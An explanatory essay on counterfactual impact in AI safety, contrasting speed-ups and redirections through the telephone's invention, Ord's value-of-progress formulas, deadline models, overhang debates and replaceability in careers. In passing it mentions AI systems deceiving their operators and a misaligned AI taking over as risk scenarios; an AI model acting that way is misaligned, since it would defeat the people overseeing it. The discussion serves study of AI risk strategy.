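# Speed-up and redirection: two forms of counterfactual impact in AI safety

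## What counterfactual impact is and the two forms it takes

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a particular contribution, such as an invention, a research paper, a law or somebody's whole career. What would have happened without the contribution is the baseline. Nobody can observe a baseline, so anyone estimating it has to rely on evidence about who else was working on the same thing, how far they had got and whether they cared enough to finish.

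Counterfactual impact matters in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, because the field has few people and perhaps little time. A researcher who discovers a way to make AI models safer has done far more good if nobody else would have found it for ten years than if a company would have found it within a year.

A contribution can depart from its baseline in two ways. A speed-up makes the same development arrive earlier than it would have. (The philosopher Toby Ord calls this an "advancement" and uses "speed-up" for a lasting change of pace.) A redirection changes what people develop, adopt or decide, and nobody undoes the change soon afterwards.

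### A speed-up: the telephone

On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech along a wire. The lawyer of Alexander Graham Bell, an amateur inventor who taught the deaf in Boston, filed a patent application. Hours later the lawyer of Elisha Gray, a professional electrical inventor, filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still under development. Both documents described the same principle, in which the voice shakes a diaphragm that moves a wire up and down in a liquid. The depth of the wire changes the circuit's resistance, so the current rises and falls with the sound. The office issued Bell's patent on 7 March, according to the National Archives' *Drawing for Improvements in Telegraphy*.

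Without Bell, the idea for the telephone would still have reached the Patent Office on the same day. By that measure, his counterfactual impact was a speed-up of a few hours.

*Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) gives a less tidy history. Gray had the idea for the telephone but little interest in pursuing it. In October 1875 he wrote to his lawyer that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". He and his financial backer saw more value in the multiplex telegraph, which would carry many messages over one wire at once. After the filings, Gray's lawyer told him that a full application the next day could still hold up Bell's patent, but advised against it. The backer told Gray to stick to telegraphs, and Gray dropped the matter. Even after watching Bell demonstrate a telephone in Philadelphia in June 1876, he expected it to make little money.

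Without Bell, Gray's caveat would have sat in a drawer, and quite possibly no telephones would have been on sale in 1877, when the first commercial ones appeared. How long the caveat would have stayed there is guesswork. According to the Library of Congress' *Inventing Telephones at the Centennial*, Thomas Edison was also at the Philadelphia exhibition. Like Bell and Gray, he had come to promote a better telegraph, and all three men soon set about improving the telephone. With that much talent so close to the problem, the delay could easily have been several years but is unlikely to have lasted decades.

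Bell also heard about Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and at once worked faster, so without Gray he might have invented the telephone later. Gray might have sold a different instrument. Hounshell points out that the first commercial telephones were improved versions of a magnet-and-diaphragm device that Bell had tried in July 1875, and did not use the liquid transmitter. A telephone from Gray could also have come later, and it could have belonged to other people, because Gray was close to Western Union, the telegraph company that Bell's own backer regarded as an enemy of progress.

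### A redirection: the boiler rule

An invented case shows redirection more clearly. Suppose a national regulator has to decide how often factories must inspect their steam boilers. It could require an inspection every two years or every ten thousand hours of use, and either rule would work. The regulator's staff lean towards the two-year rule, but an engineer writes a memo that persuades them to choose the hours rule instead. It takes effect on the same date the two-year rule would have. Factories buy hour meters, inspectors use them to plan their rounds, and insurers write hours into their policies. Ten years later nobody proposes a change, because switching would cost more than it could save.

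The memo changed which boilers get inspected and when, and it still affects this today, but it didn't make anything happen sooner. A redirection has to last to count as one, because if the regulator had returned to the calendar after six months, the memo would have had almost no lasting effect. A redirection doesn't have to be an improvement; counting hours, for example, may be slightly worse than using the calendar.

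### Most contributions do both

Most contributions fall somewhere between pure speed-up and pure redirection. The first person to build something seldom builds exactly what the runner-up would have built, and early choices can last. A speed-up can also change the outcome, because the rest of the world does not speed up with it. If a safety technique appears two years sooner, it may reach engineers while they are still designing a product instead of after they have sold it. Lawmakers have two years less to prepare for a dangerous technology that arrives two years sooner.

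Where a contribution falls on this range depends on when the thing would have happened anyway, in what form, and how long the difference lasted. The boiler rule would have come on the same day but as a two-year rule, and the difference has lasted ten years so far. The answers for the telephone are rougher. The patent filing would have come within hours, but the product might have come some years later, perhaps with a liquid transmitter. A head start lasts only until the thing would have existed anyway. If Gray or Edison would have had telephones on sale by 1880, Bell's contribution to the existence of telephones was the three years of calls before that. Any effect on the network's design or ownership could have lasted much longer.

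### Why contributions look larger than they are

Observers see the person who did the work but not whoever would otherwise have done it. Sometimes they also have reasons to tell the story that way. The Library of Congress notes that the tale of Bell as a lone inventor took shape to defend a lucrative patent. Three mechanisms make a contribution's apparent impact differ from its real impact.

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if the contributor had not. If a laboratory has two equally good applicants for one post, whichever applicant it hires adds little to its output that the other would not have.

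Parallel discovery occurs when two or more groups reach the same result without learning it from each other, as Bell and Gray more or less did with the telephone. If one group had not done the work, another would still have found the result.

A fast follower is a group that copies a first mover's approach soon after the first mover demonstrates it. Copying cuts short any advantage the first mover hoped to gain from being ahead or different.

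These cases differ in what they reveal about the baseline. Parallel discovery leaves a record in patents or publication dates, which is good evidence of replaceability. Replaceability itself leaves no record, because the stand-in never had to act. A fast follower's copy is poor evidence of what the follower would have done alone, because the follower had already seen the thing work. Copying can even enlarge the first mover's impact by spreading it, though often in a diluted form. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced a policy in September 2023 setting conditions for continuing to deploy its models, and that Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Have we already lost?* judges many of the company policies that came after Anthropic's to be "substantially less strict".

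### The 2026 argument about the safety movement

Much of the work that people credit to AI safety, or blame on it, is of four kinds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, when it produces an output. Evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do, and developers and governments use them to judge its risks. Compute policy governs AI through rules on chips and on the amount of calculation used to train and run it. Someone else might have supplied each of these anyway, for ordinary commercial or political reasons.

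In 2026, a public dispute arose over how strong such stories are as evidence. It began partly with an apology from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who in 2015 had criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for its growing interest in AI risk. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) told readers of the movement's online forum that his criticism had been a mistake, and that the people who took AI seriously back then had gone on to do very influential work.

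One reader replied that being right about AI is different from changing its course, and that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. The reader argued that films had made superintelligent machines familiar decades before the movement existed, that companies would have paid for interpretability anyway because customers do not want a black box, and that a firm selling a reliable product has strong reason to study how its models misbehave. Defenders of the movement pointed to government safety institutes with better staff than they would otherwise have had, independent evaluators such as METR, and programmes that brought talented people into the field. They granted that some of this would have happened anyway, but added that "happening earlier is still better".

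That last remark is a claim of speed-up, but the defenders did not give the date it needs. A list of institutions shows what exists but provides no baseline for comparison. The sceptical case is also incomplete, since a motive to do something does not determine when anyone will do it. Gray had the idea, the skill, the money and a lawyer on hand, but he decided on commercial grounds not to pursue the telephone.

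Other critics held that the movement had had a large and harmful effect. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, argues that people worried about AI co-invented RLHF and worked out the scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a language model improves as they enlarge it. Without that predictability, the post argues, nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. It concedes that "perhaps all this would have happened anyway". Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, includes the movement's part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the possible harms, but still puts the chance that the movement's effect so far has been good at about 60 per cent, with very little confidence in the figure.

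The sharpest criticism was of reasoning about baselines at all. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in his series *What just happened?* (2026) that the field had planned to advance alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) faster than capabilities (what the systems can do), and had mostly done the reverse. He blames a pattern called "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and so become a main cause of it. The second essay in the series adds that the "someone else" who would supposedly have done the work was often another safety-minded researcher with the same excuse.

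The right baseline for counterfactual impact depends on whether one is judging a person, a laboratory or a whole community. Suppose three laboratories could each release a certain system this year, and the next group able to do so would need five more years. Without any one of the three, the system would still come out this year, so each laboratory's own counterfactual impact on the date is zero. The release is overdetermined, meaning that several independent causes would each have brought it about. But if all three laboratories grew out of one movement, that movement sped up the release by five years, because without it the next group would have been the first to release the system.

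Some replies to Ngo concerned timing and others concerned content. One commenter thought language models would have come "sooner or later", so the harm was in losing time for slow research in which each idea depends on the one before. Another answered that Anthropic had done more alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, which is a claim of redirection. A third asked how Ngo was assessing the counterfactual. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* questions whether the community could have held the technology back even if it had tried, because its rivals were so close. In July 2024, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index of AI capabilities.

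Both camps are tempted to use a strict baseline for credit and a loose one for blame, or the reverse. If companies would soon have paid for interpretability without the movement, they would probably have found RLHF and scaling laws as well, and the movement deserves little credit or blame. Anyone who credits it with the institutes but excuses it for the acceleration has to show that capabilities work was easier to replace than safety work. That is plausible, since far more money was available for a useful chatbot than for a safety test, but it has to be argued separately for each contribution.

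## What it is worth to bring a development forward

If a medicine saves 10,000 lives a year, bringing it forward by two years saves 20,000 people. The lives it saves after that don't add to the figure, because the world would have had the medicine by then anyway.

Some speed-ups have wider effects, because one development brings others forward with it. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) distinguished three kinds of benefit a good deed can have. Saving a child's life has the "proximate" benefit that the child lives. It may also speed up development very slightly, if the child grows up to contribute to the country's economy. And it may cause a "trajectory change", a shift in where the world is heading. Beckstead's example of a speed-up is Thomas Edison's light bulb, which someone else would have invented later. His example of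 a trajectory change is the US Constitution, which a different group of men could easily have written differently and which is now hard to amend. A trajectory change is a redirection on a very long timescale. Beckstead reserves the term for effects that last longer than the usual cases of path dependence, in which early steps settle a later outcome.

### The area under the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord works out how much each kind of change is worth. Suppose we could measure how well things are going for humanity at any time t, as a value per year, v(t). This value is v0 at present, when t = 0, and vτ at time τ, when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve of v(t) between those times, which equals the average of v(t) multiplied by τ.

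Suppose a burst of faster progress puts the whole of civilisation ahead of its baseline by a short time δt. To see what this is worth, we can split the baseline future into A, the next δt at roughly today's level, and B, everything after it, so V = A + B. The speed-up makes humanity skip A and start B at once.

The effect at the far end depends on why humanity's future ends. If the end date is fixed, because the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, then humanity finishes B early and has an extra stretch, C, of length δt left over. The new total is B + C, so the gain is C − A. Over a short time the curve's height hardly changes, so both pieces are nearly rectangles, with areas of about v0 × δt for A and vτ × δt for C. The gain is therefore about (vτ − v0)δt.

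If progress itself brings about humanity's end, speeding up progress makes the end come sooner too. This would happen if, say, some invention always destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity then gets only B and loses A, so the speed-up is worth about −v0δt, a loss as long as life today is worth having. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

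Suppose the present level is 1, the final level is 10 and the speed-up is half a year. If the end date is fixed, the speed-up is worth (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5, in units of one year at today's level. If the end date also comes half a year earlier, the speed-up is worth −0.5.

The gain if the end date is fixed is nine times the loss if it is not, which helps the case for progress. If p is the chance that the end date is fixed, the expected value of the half-year is 4.5p − 0.5(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 10 per cent. Ord gives the same threshold for the case where final years are ten times as good as present ones, and thinks this is a promising way to rescue the argument for advancing progress. He takes no view on which kind of ending is more likely, but complains that historians and economists who praise progress rarely ask, although faster progress might hasten an end caused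 by war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy.

Neither formula includes the length of the future. In the example, gaining half a year is worth 4.5 whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher final level. Ord thinks that advancing everything by one year might take roughly the combined effort of everyone alive for a year, so realistic speed-ups are more likely to be days, each worth about 0.025.

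### Comparison with a lasting improvement

Ord's "enhancement" raises the value of every future year by the same proportion. If it multiplies each year's value by γ, it adds (γ − 1) times the average level times τ. Suppose the future in the example lasts a million years and averages 8 a year. An enhancement of 0.01 per cent is then worth 0.0001 × 8 × 1,000,000 = 800. That is nearly 180 times the value of the half-year speed-up, and matching it would take a speed-up of about 89 years.

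The enhancement is worth 800 almost entirely because it persists. It adds an average of 0.0008 a year, so it would take more than 5,600 years to overtake the 4.5 from the half-year speed-up. If it lasted only for the coming century, with life at about today's level, it would be worth 0.01. This comparison therefore doesn't support redirections that people reverse after a few decades, which include most rules, standards and research fashions.

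Ord doubts that many improvements would last. Someone who proposes an enhancement has to explain why people wouldn't make the same improvement later anyway. In the online discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that later people may not want it. If one society is run by people who aim at happiness and another by people who aim at satisfying preferences, the second has no reason to switch, even if the first produces more value. Ord accepted that values can lock in, but said he would count such a large and permanent error as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, rather than a missed enhancement.

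Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, had made a similar reply to Beckstead a decade earlier. He wrote that becoming permanently stuck in a very poor state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that civilisations that avoid one might drift towards the best track anyway. If they do, small trajectory changes fade and only the catastrophes matter. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. He answered that unless people can be highly confident of such a drift, they cannot be confident from the size of the future alone that preventing catastrophes matters more than making other lasting improvements. Neither had evidence of how civilisations develop from start to finish, so the question remains open.

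The value of preventing a catastrophe is calculated in the same way as the value of an enhancement. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving some near-term danger, raising that to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 per cent. With the example's numbers, and the million years counted as what humanity gets if it survives, Ord's simplified formula gives this increase a value of 100,000. An improvement of one part in a million would be worth 8, close to the 9 for a one-year speed-up, and Ord thinks it looks much easier to achieve. Preventing extinction also automatically meets the requirement that the effect last, since nobody could later undo an extinction.

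### When a change of pace is only a change of date

A contribution might seem to make all later progress faster, rather than just bring it forward by a fixed amount. People would then achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so the gap between the new future and the old one would keep widening. With a fixed end date, Ord values a lasting change of pace by a factor γ at about (vτ − average level) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ. With the example's numbers, a 1 per cent increase in pace is worth nearly 20,000.

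But that figure assumes the change would never have happened otherwise. If it would have happened anyway, the contribution only made it start sooner. Suppose somebody else would have introduced the same 1 per cent improvement fifty years later. For fifty years the world advances 1 per cent faster than its baseline, which puts it half a year ahead. Then the baseline speeds up by the same amount and the gap stops growing. The contribution is therefore a half-year speed-up, worth about 4.5 instead of 20,000.

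Ord's historical example is the agricultural revolution, which greatly quickened human progress. It began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Scholars still debate whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all if it hadn't begun as it did. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so it is a better candidate for a change in the pace of progress that depended on its inventors.

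MacAskill was even more sceptical. In the discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he argued that growth must eventually flatten out or hit a physical limit, such as how fast people can settle other stars. After that, everyone moves at the pace the limit allows, so an earlier speed-up amounts to reaching the limit sooner. Ord claimed only that the possibility remained open.

### What the framework assumes

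The calculations above rest on several assumptions, most of which Ord states. It must be possible to add up value and to assign each part of it to a particular time. Many theories of what makes the world good meet these conditions, but some do not, such as the theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The future must also be finite, because otherwise it has no end at which to assess what value the speed-up lost. Finally, the framework covers only value, not rights or rules that people should never break.

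Ord also gives a benefit the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists often discount later benefits, and some do so only because people prefer to have good things sooner. With enough of that discounting, a speed-up can look good even when it shortens the future. Ord finds this troubling because it sacrifices future benefits for present ones.

The most important assumption for AI safety is that everything moves forward together. Science, wealth, laws, moral attitudes and dangerous inventions all arrive δt sooner, in the same order and with the same gaps between them. No real contribution speeds up everything equally. If a researcher finds a safety technique two years early, other developments still arrive at almost the same time as they would have anyway, so the technique can be worth far more or far less than two years of ordinary benefits.

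### Deadlines

Some results help only if they arrive in time. A method for checking whether an AI system is deceiving its operators is most useful before they put the system in charge of anything important. If deploying the system without the method would be catastrophic, the method has to be ready by the deployment date. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post criticising safety researchers who advance AI capabilities, calls the release of the first "lethal" system a "hard deadline" for solving alignment.

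A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much a deadline matters. It assumes that if the actual discoverer had not found the result, others would have found it at a constant rate h per year, so the average wait would have been 1/h years. The chance that the result would have come too late for a deadline D years away is then e^(−hD), where e is about 2.718. This formula comes from dividing the D years into very short slices, in each of which the others fail with a probability slightly below 1, and multiplying those probabilities.

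With h = 0.5, others take two years on average. If the deadline is two years away, the chance that they miss it is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. If it is ten years away, the chance is e^(−5), or under 1 per cent. The average speed-up is two years in both cases, but the discoverer is far more likely to have made the difference between a safe deployment and an unsafe one when the deadline is two years away.

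The chance that others miss the deadline depends only on the product of h and D. An obscure result that others would find at a rate of 0.1 per year, or after ten years on average, has the same 37 per cent chance of missing a deadline ten years away as the easier result has of missing one two years away. A researcher who wants to make a difference before a distant deadline should therefore look for problems that few others are likely to solve, though even fairly popular problems can be worth the effort when the deadline is near. Historians and sociologists have tried to measure h for past discoveries, and their results differ by field.

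In practice, the rate of discovery may climb as a deadline approaches and frightened companies hire more people, which makes a miss less likely. It may also be zero for the first five years, if the work takes that long and nobody else has started. A late result may still have some value, for example if operators can add the method to a running system. Nobody knows the deadline D, either. If it is equally likely to be two or ten years away, then with h = 0.5 the risk of a miss is about 19 per cent, nearly all of it from the two-year case.

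The model also assumes that the deadline doesn't depend on the discovery. But a safety technique that makes AI systems more useful may hasten the deployment it was meant to prepare for, which would cancel part of the time gained.

### The order in which things arrive

Two technologies may both be inevitable while the order of their arrival is still open. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) bases a policy on this idea and calls it differential technological development. He argues that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or large factories, some country or company will probably develop it even if others agree to a ban. Imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but for a machine that copies itself in the wild and destroys living things, a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how quickly each technology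 develops, and perhaps which comes first, so Bostrom recommends holding back the dangerous ones and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

In biotechnology, differential technological development means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. A weapon may do little harm if the vaccine comes a year before it, but a vaccine that comes a year after the weapon is too late to prevent the harm. Either way, the world has the same technologies a decade later, but the change in timing alone has redirected what happened to people. Bostrom coined the term, but Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that the idea is older.

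Bostrom applied the reasoning to AI as well, and favoured an early date. He argued that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. That argument leaves out what people might do with the extra years if superintelligence came later. If they would spend them learning how to control it, the danger would depend on when it arrived.

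Ord uses the same idea to argue that if advancing all progress would be bad, but advancing some parts of it would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing the whole. He thinks this argument could support moral and institutional progress and even a delay to technological, economic and scientific progress, a conclusion few enthusiasts for progress would welcome.

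In AI safety, people often use differential development to defend work that advances both alignment and capabilities. They argue that a project improves the balance if it produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objects that the units are not interchangeable. He asks readers to imagine that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can divide 900 of those years among themselves in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 years of continuous thought, one step after another. People can work on the four problems side by side, but hiring more people won't finish any of them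 in less than 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve the four long problems, which need 25. Suppose a project completes all 900 of the divisible person-years and, as a side effect, brings AGI forward by two years. The project has done ninety per cent of the work, but it has made success impossible, because AGI now arrives after 24 years, before the long problems can be solved.

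Soares thinks that real alignment research is similar. Many researchers could share the work of observing how existing models behave. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is slower, and sometimes no one sees past the old concepts until a new generation has grown up with them. Soares argues that even if researchers flock to the problem once AGI is close, they won't add calendar years, and gives Einstein's theory of general relativity as an example of work that was not done by a large group.

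Readers objected to the model on several grounds. One pointed out that Soares's examples of slow work come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can be divided among many people, as wartime technical progress shows. The response was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers become useful once someone has worked out what to build. Another reader asked whether building AGI also has a part that must be done in sequence. If it does, capabilities work on the divisible part hardly brings AGI forward, and a safety researcher who does some of it does little harm. A third thought that AI developers' attitudes might matter more than dates, and that the most valuable time falls between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having a system far beyond human ability. Keeping real systems close to what is technically possible might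 lengthen that period.

These objections weaken the numbers in *A note about differential technological development* more than its logic. The 25-year figure is invented, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to happen in sequence. But if any important part does, the research cannot be valued by adding up person-years, and losing two years may do more harm than the work that shortened the timeline did good.

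Automated research could change the value of a speed-up. Economists have long known that a second research team may only repeat the first team's work, which adds almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this point to AI that does research. More researchers, human or artificial, speed up progress only to the extent that the work can be divided into different useful tasks. A million AI researchers would therefore finish Soares's 900 person-years quickly but might get no further with the four long problems. AI researchers that think much faster than people could make progress on those too, by fitting years of sequential thought into months. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues for trying extremely hard to automate the work, because there may be a great deal of it and little time. It also warns that the same AI labour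 could accelerate capabilities, which would bring the deadline forward as well.

### Leads that fade

The lead gained from a speed-up can also disappear, if progress later slows down or would have sped up in the baseline. Ord values such a temporary lead at (ve − v0)δt, where ve is the value per year when the lead runs out. In the running example, a half-year lead that lasts until value per year has risen from 1 to 1.5 is worth 0.25, compared with 4.5 for a lead that lasts to a fixed end. A temporary lead avoids the problem of the moving end date, because the future ends when it would have ended anyway.

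Leads fade partly because technologies depend on each other. Ord notes that an advance in one area may have to wait for the areas that did not advance. For example, a chip design that no factory can yet make brings no benefit until factories catch up, and by then others may have had the same idea.

A reader of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* argued that sufficiently advanced AI will reach any given milestone so quickly that earlier efforts to speed up other things will hardly have mattered. If AI made research fifty times faster, for example, a field would need only about a week to make up a lead that takes a year to build today. Ord called this a great point and agreed that advancing AI might roughly advance everything. But he still thought it easier to cut existential risk by 0.0001 per cent than to bring AI forward by a year without adding more risk than the year was worth.

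The best-known argument about fading in AI concerns overhangs. An overhang is unused potential that people could quickly put to use, such as chips that nobody has yet used for training, or abilities that a model already has but nobody has learned to draw out. If AI developers hold back, the overhang grows because chips and algorithms keep improving. When somebody uses it, capabilities jump. On this view, a speed-up today uses up potential that would otherwise have made later progress faster, so dangerous systems arrive only a little earlier, or no earlier, and society has more warning before they do.

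Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, has used this argument to defend the technique. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, used a version of it against proposals to slow AI down. He argued that a slowdown could make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over, because the AI would have better chips and more efficient algorithms.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that nobody can use up an overhang without discovering new capabilities, and that new capabilities lead to more. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone knew the trick outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model. Once it became public, laboratories began training models to reason this way, and the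 models improved significantly. The post claims that the delay had slowed progress drastically. Shah asked for evidence of "drastically", and the post offers none beyond the sequence of events.

The post also warns that small early gains have large effects later, because progress compounds. Shah's reply to this was more convincing. Suppose that capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10 per cent at once. Ordinary progress would have delivered that 10 per cent in about 50 days, so every later milestone comes 50 days sooner, whether the discovery came early or late. The absolute gap in capability grows, but the lead remains 50 days. Shah observed that in the post's own graph, the supposedly small gain was equal to a third or a half of all the time left before catastrophe.

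Another reader raised the possibility that growth is faster than exponential, in which case compounding would matter. In one such pattern, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. A 10 per cent gain in capability then removes one eleventh of the remaining time, which is about eleven months if ten years remain and two months if two years remain. Progress might follow this pattern if AI systems did more and more of the research that improves them. Early contributions would then remove more time than late ones, and using up an overhang early would be riskier than it looks.

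The same reader described two extreme cases that show when the overhang argument works. In one, all that remains before AGI is to use up an overhang, and using it up faster is plainly bad. In the other, everyone knows that AGI will arrive in exactly, say, ten years. Pressing a button delivers the next five years of capabilities research at once, then all such research stops for five years before resuming on its old course. AGI still arrives in year ten, so safety researchers lose no time, and for the first five years they have more advanced systems to study than they otherwise would have.

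Real cases resemble the button only if somebody would almost certainly have used the overhang anyway, and if using it early does not accelerate what comes afterwards. Shah agreed that having less time for alignment research is bad, all else being equal, and held only that smaller overhangs are a benefit to weigh against it. But the lead fades only if progress slows down afterwards. An impressive demonstration tends to attract money and talented people, and gives everyone longer to build on it, so the five years of slower progress that follow the button may never happen in a real case.

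## Replaceability: what would have happened in a contributor's absence

A speed-up is worth little if somebody else was about to do the same thing. When someone contributes by taking a job, the employer can often find a replacement among the other applicants. Much of the thinking about replaceability therefore comes from career advice, especially from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers that do a lot of good. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon seems to have saved 100 lives, but if they had turned down the post, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients.

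### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

An early article, 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, applied the idea to people considering investment banking so they could give away half their pay. Suppose banking harms the public. If an ethical applicant turns down the job, the bank hires someone else, who does much the same harm and probably gives very little to charity. The article concluded that taking the job did less harm than it seemed to, though not zero.

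Other people dropped that qualification. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the blogger Ben Kuhn complained that they were using replaceability as an all-purpose excuse for unethical work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed in a comment that people misused the argument, but wrote that his organisation had never claimed a replaceable worker's direct impact was zero. In its 2015 article, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes suggested direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It apologised, partly because the argument may have put people off working for good organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. Its corrected view was that replaceability makes a worker's true impact smaller than it appears, but that it is usually hard to know by how much. A job that appears very harmful would still be very harmful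 if its true impact were half as large.

The organisation now applies this view to jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) finds little merit in the argument that any harmful work will get done anyway because these companies attract so many applicants. A job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another willing worker means more work gets done. The article recommends some jobs in safety, governance and security, but advises against most others unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders.

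It also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. That is less convincing, because if nobody can model the effect, nobody can be sure it is small. Paul Christiano had raised a similar objection to Kuhn's post. He thought that when a labour market is hard to understand, it is sensible to start from ordinary supply and demand rather than assume that one more applicant means one more worker.

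Another justification for capabilities work does not assume that someone else would otherwise have done it. One of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. If every researcher contributed equally, a year of that person's work would advance the field by about an hour and a half. The expert thought a safety-minded person could learn enough on the job to outweigh that speed-up, but did not extend the argument to whole laboratories or large funders. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument but is wary of it, because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

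### The chain of displacement

The surgeon example compares two people in the same post. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the "Simple Analysis" and argued that it is incomplete because it omits what the person who doesn't get the job does instead.

Suppose you take a job in which your work is worth 100 a year. If you had turned it down, the employer would have hired a runner-up whose work there would have been worth 80. Because you accepted, the runner-up does other work, worth 30. You also gave up another job, in which your work would have been worth 20.

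| | You take the job | You turn it down |
|---|---|---|
| Your work | 100 | 20 |
| The runner-up's work | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 100 |

If you take the job, you produce 100 a year there and the runner-up produces 30 elsewhere, for a total of 130. If you don't, the runner-up produces 80 in the job and you produce 20 elsewhere, for a total of 100. Your impact is therefore 30 a year, which is far less than the 100 you seem to contribute but more than the 20 by which you outperform the runner-up. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calculates impact as the value of the work, minus the part that would have happened anyway, plus the value of whatever the freed person does instead. Here that gives 100 − 80 + 30 = 50, which is too high because it omits the 20 you would have produced elsewhere.

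Your impact depends heavily on what the runner-up would do instead. If they find nothing useful to do, your impact is zero, and if their other work is worth 70, your impact is 70. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discussed why replaceability seldom eliminates a person's impact in a field full of people with similar aims. If there is a good replacement, taking the job frees a good person for other work, and if there isn't, the work depends on you. Koehler, who was interviewing Todd, pointed out that if a field has only a hundred good openings, whoever takes the last one leaves the runner-up with nowhere useful to go. Todd replied that the runner-up could still take an ordinary job and donate, but accepted that this might be worth much less.

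The chain can continue. If the runner-up hadn't taken their other job, a third person might have done work worth 25 in it, but that person now does work worth 10 elsewhere. The runner-up's move then adds only 30 − 25 + 10 = 15, which cuts your impact from 30 to 15. Somebody may also fill the job you gave up, which raises your impact again.

Nobody can follow such a chain to its end, but 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) uses economics to estimate how many extra jobs of a certain type are created when one more person is willing to do them. In a competitive market, the number is between zero and one. The newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for other fields. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to the wage change, the newcomer adds half a job. If employers respond three times as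 strongly as workers, the newcomer adds 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, of a job.

The number is close to zero for British barristers, because training places are roughly fixed in number. It may be above a half in charities, where people who want that kind of work are slow to leave when pay falls. These are informed guesses, since economists have measured the responses in very few industries. In 2020 Todd guessed that the average was 0.5, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient".

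A vacancy changes the result more than most of these refinements. Suppose that if you turned the job down, it would stay empty for a year before the runner-up took it. During that year the runner-up does the same other work whatever you decide, so your impact is your 100 minus your 20, or 80. After that your impact falls to 30 a year. Over three years you add 80 + 30 + 30 = 140, compared with 90 if the runner-up could have started at once. If nobody else would ever have filled the post, you add 240.

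### "If I do not do it, someone else will"

The replaceability argument is that if I didn't do the work, someone else would do it just as well, just as soon and with the same aims, so the result would be the same either way. People use this argument both to excuse harmful work and to dismiss useful work.

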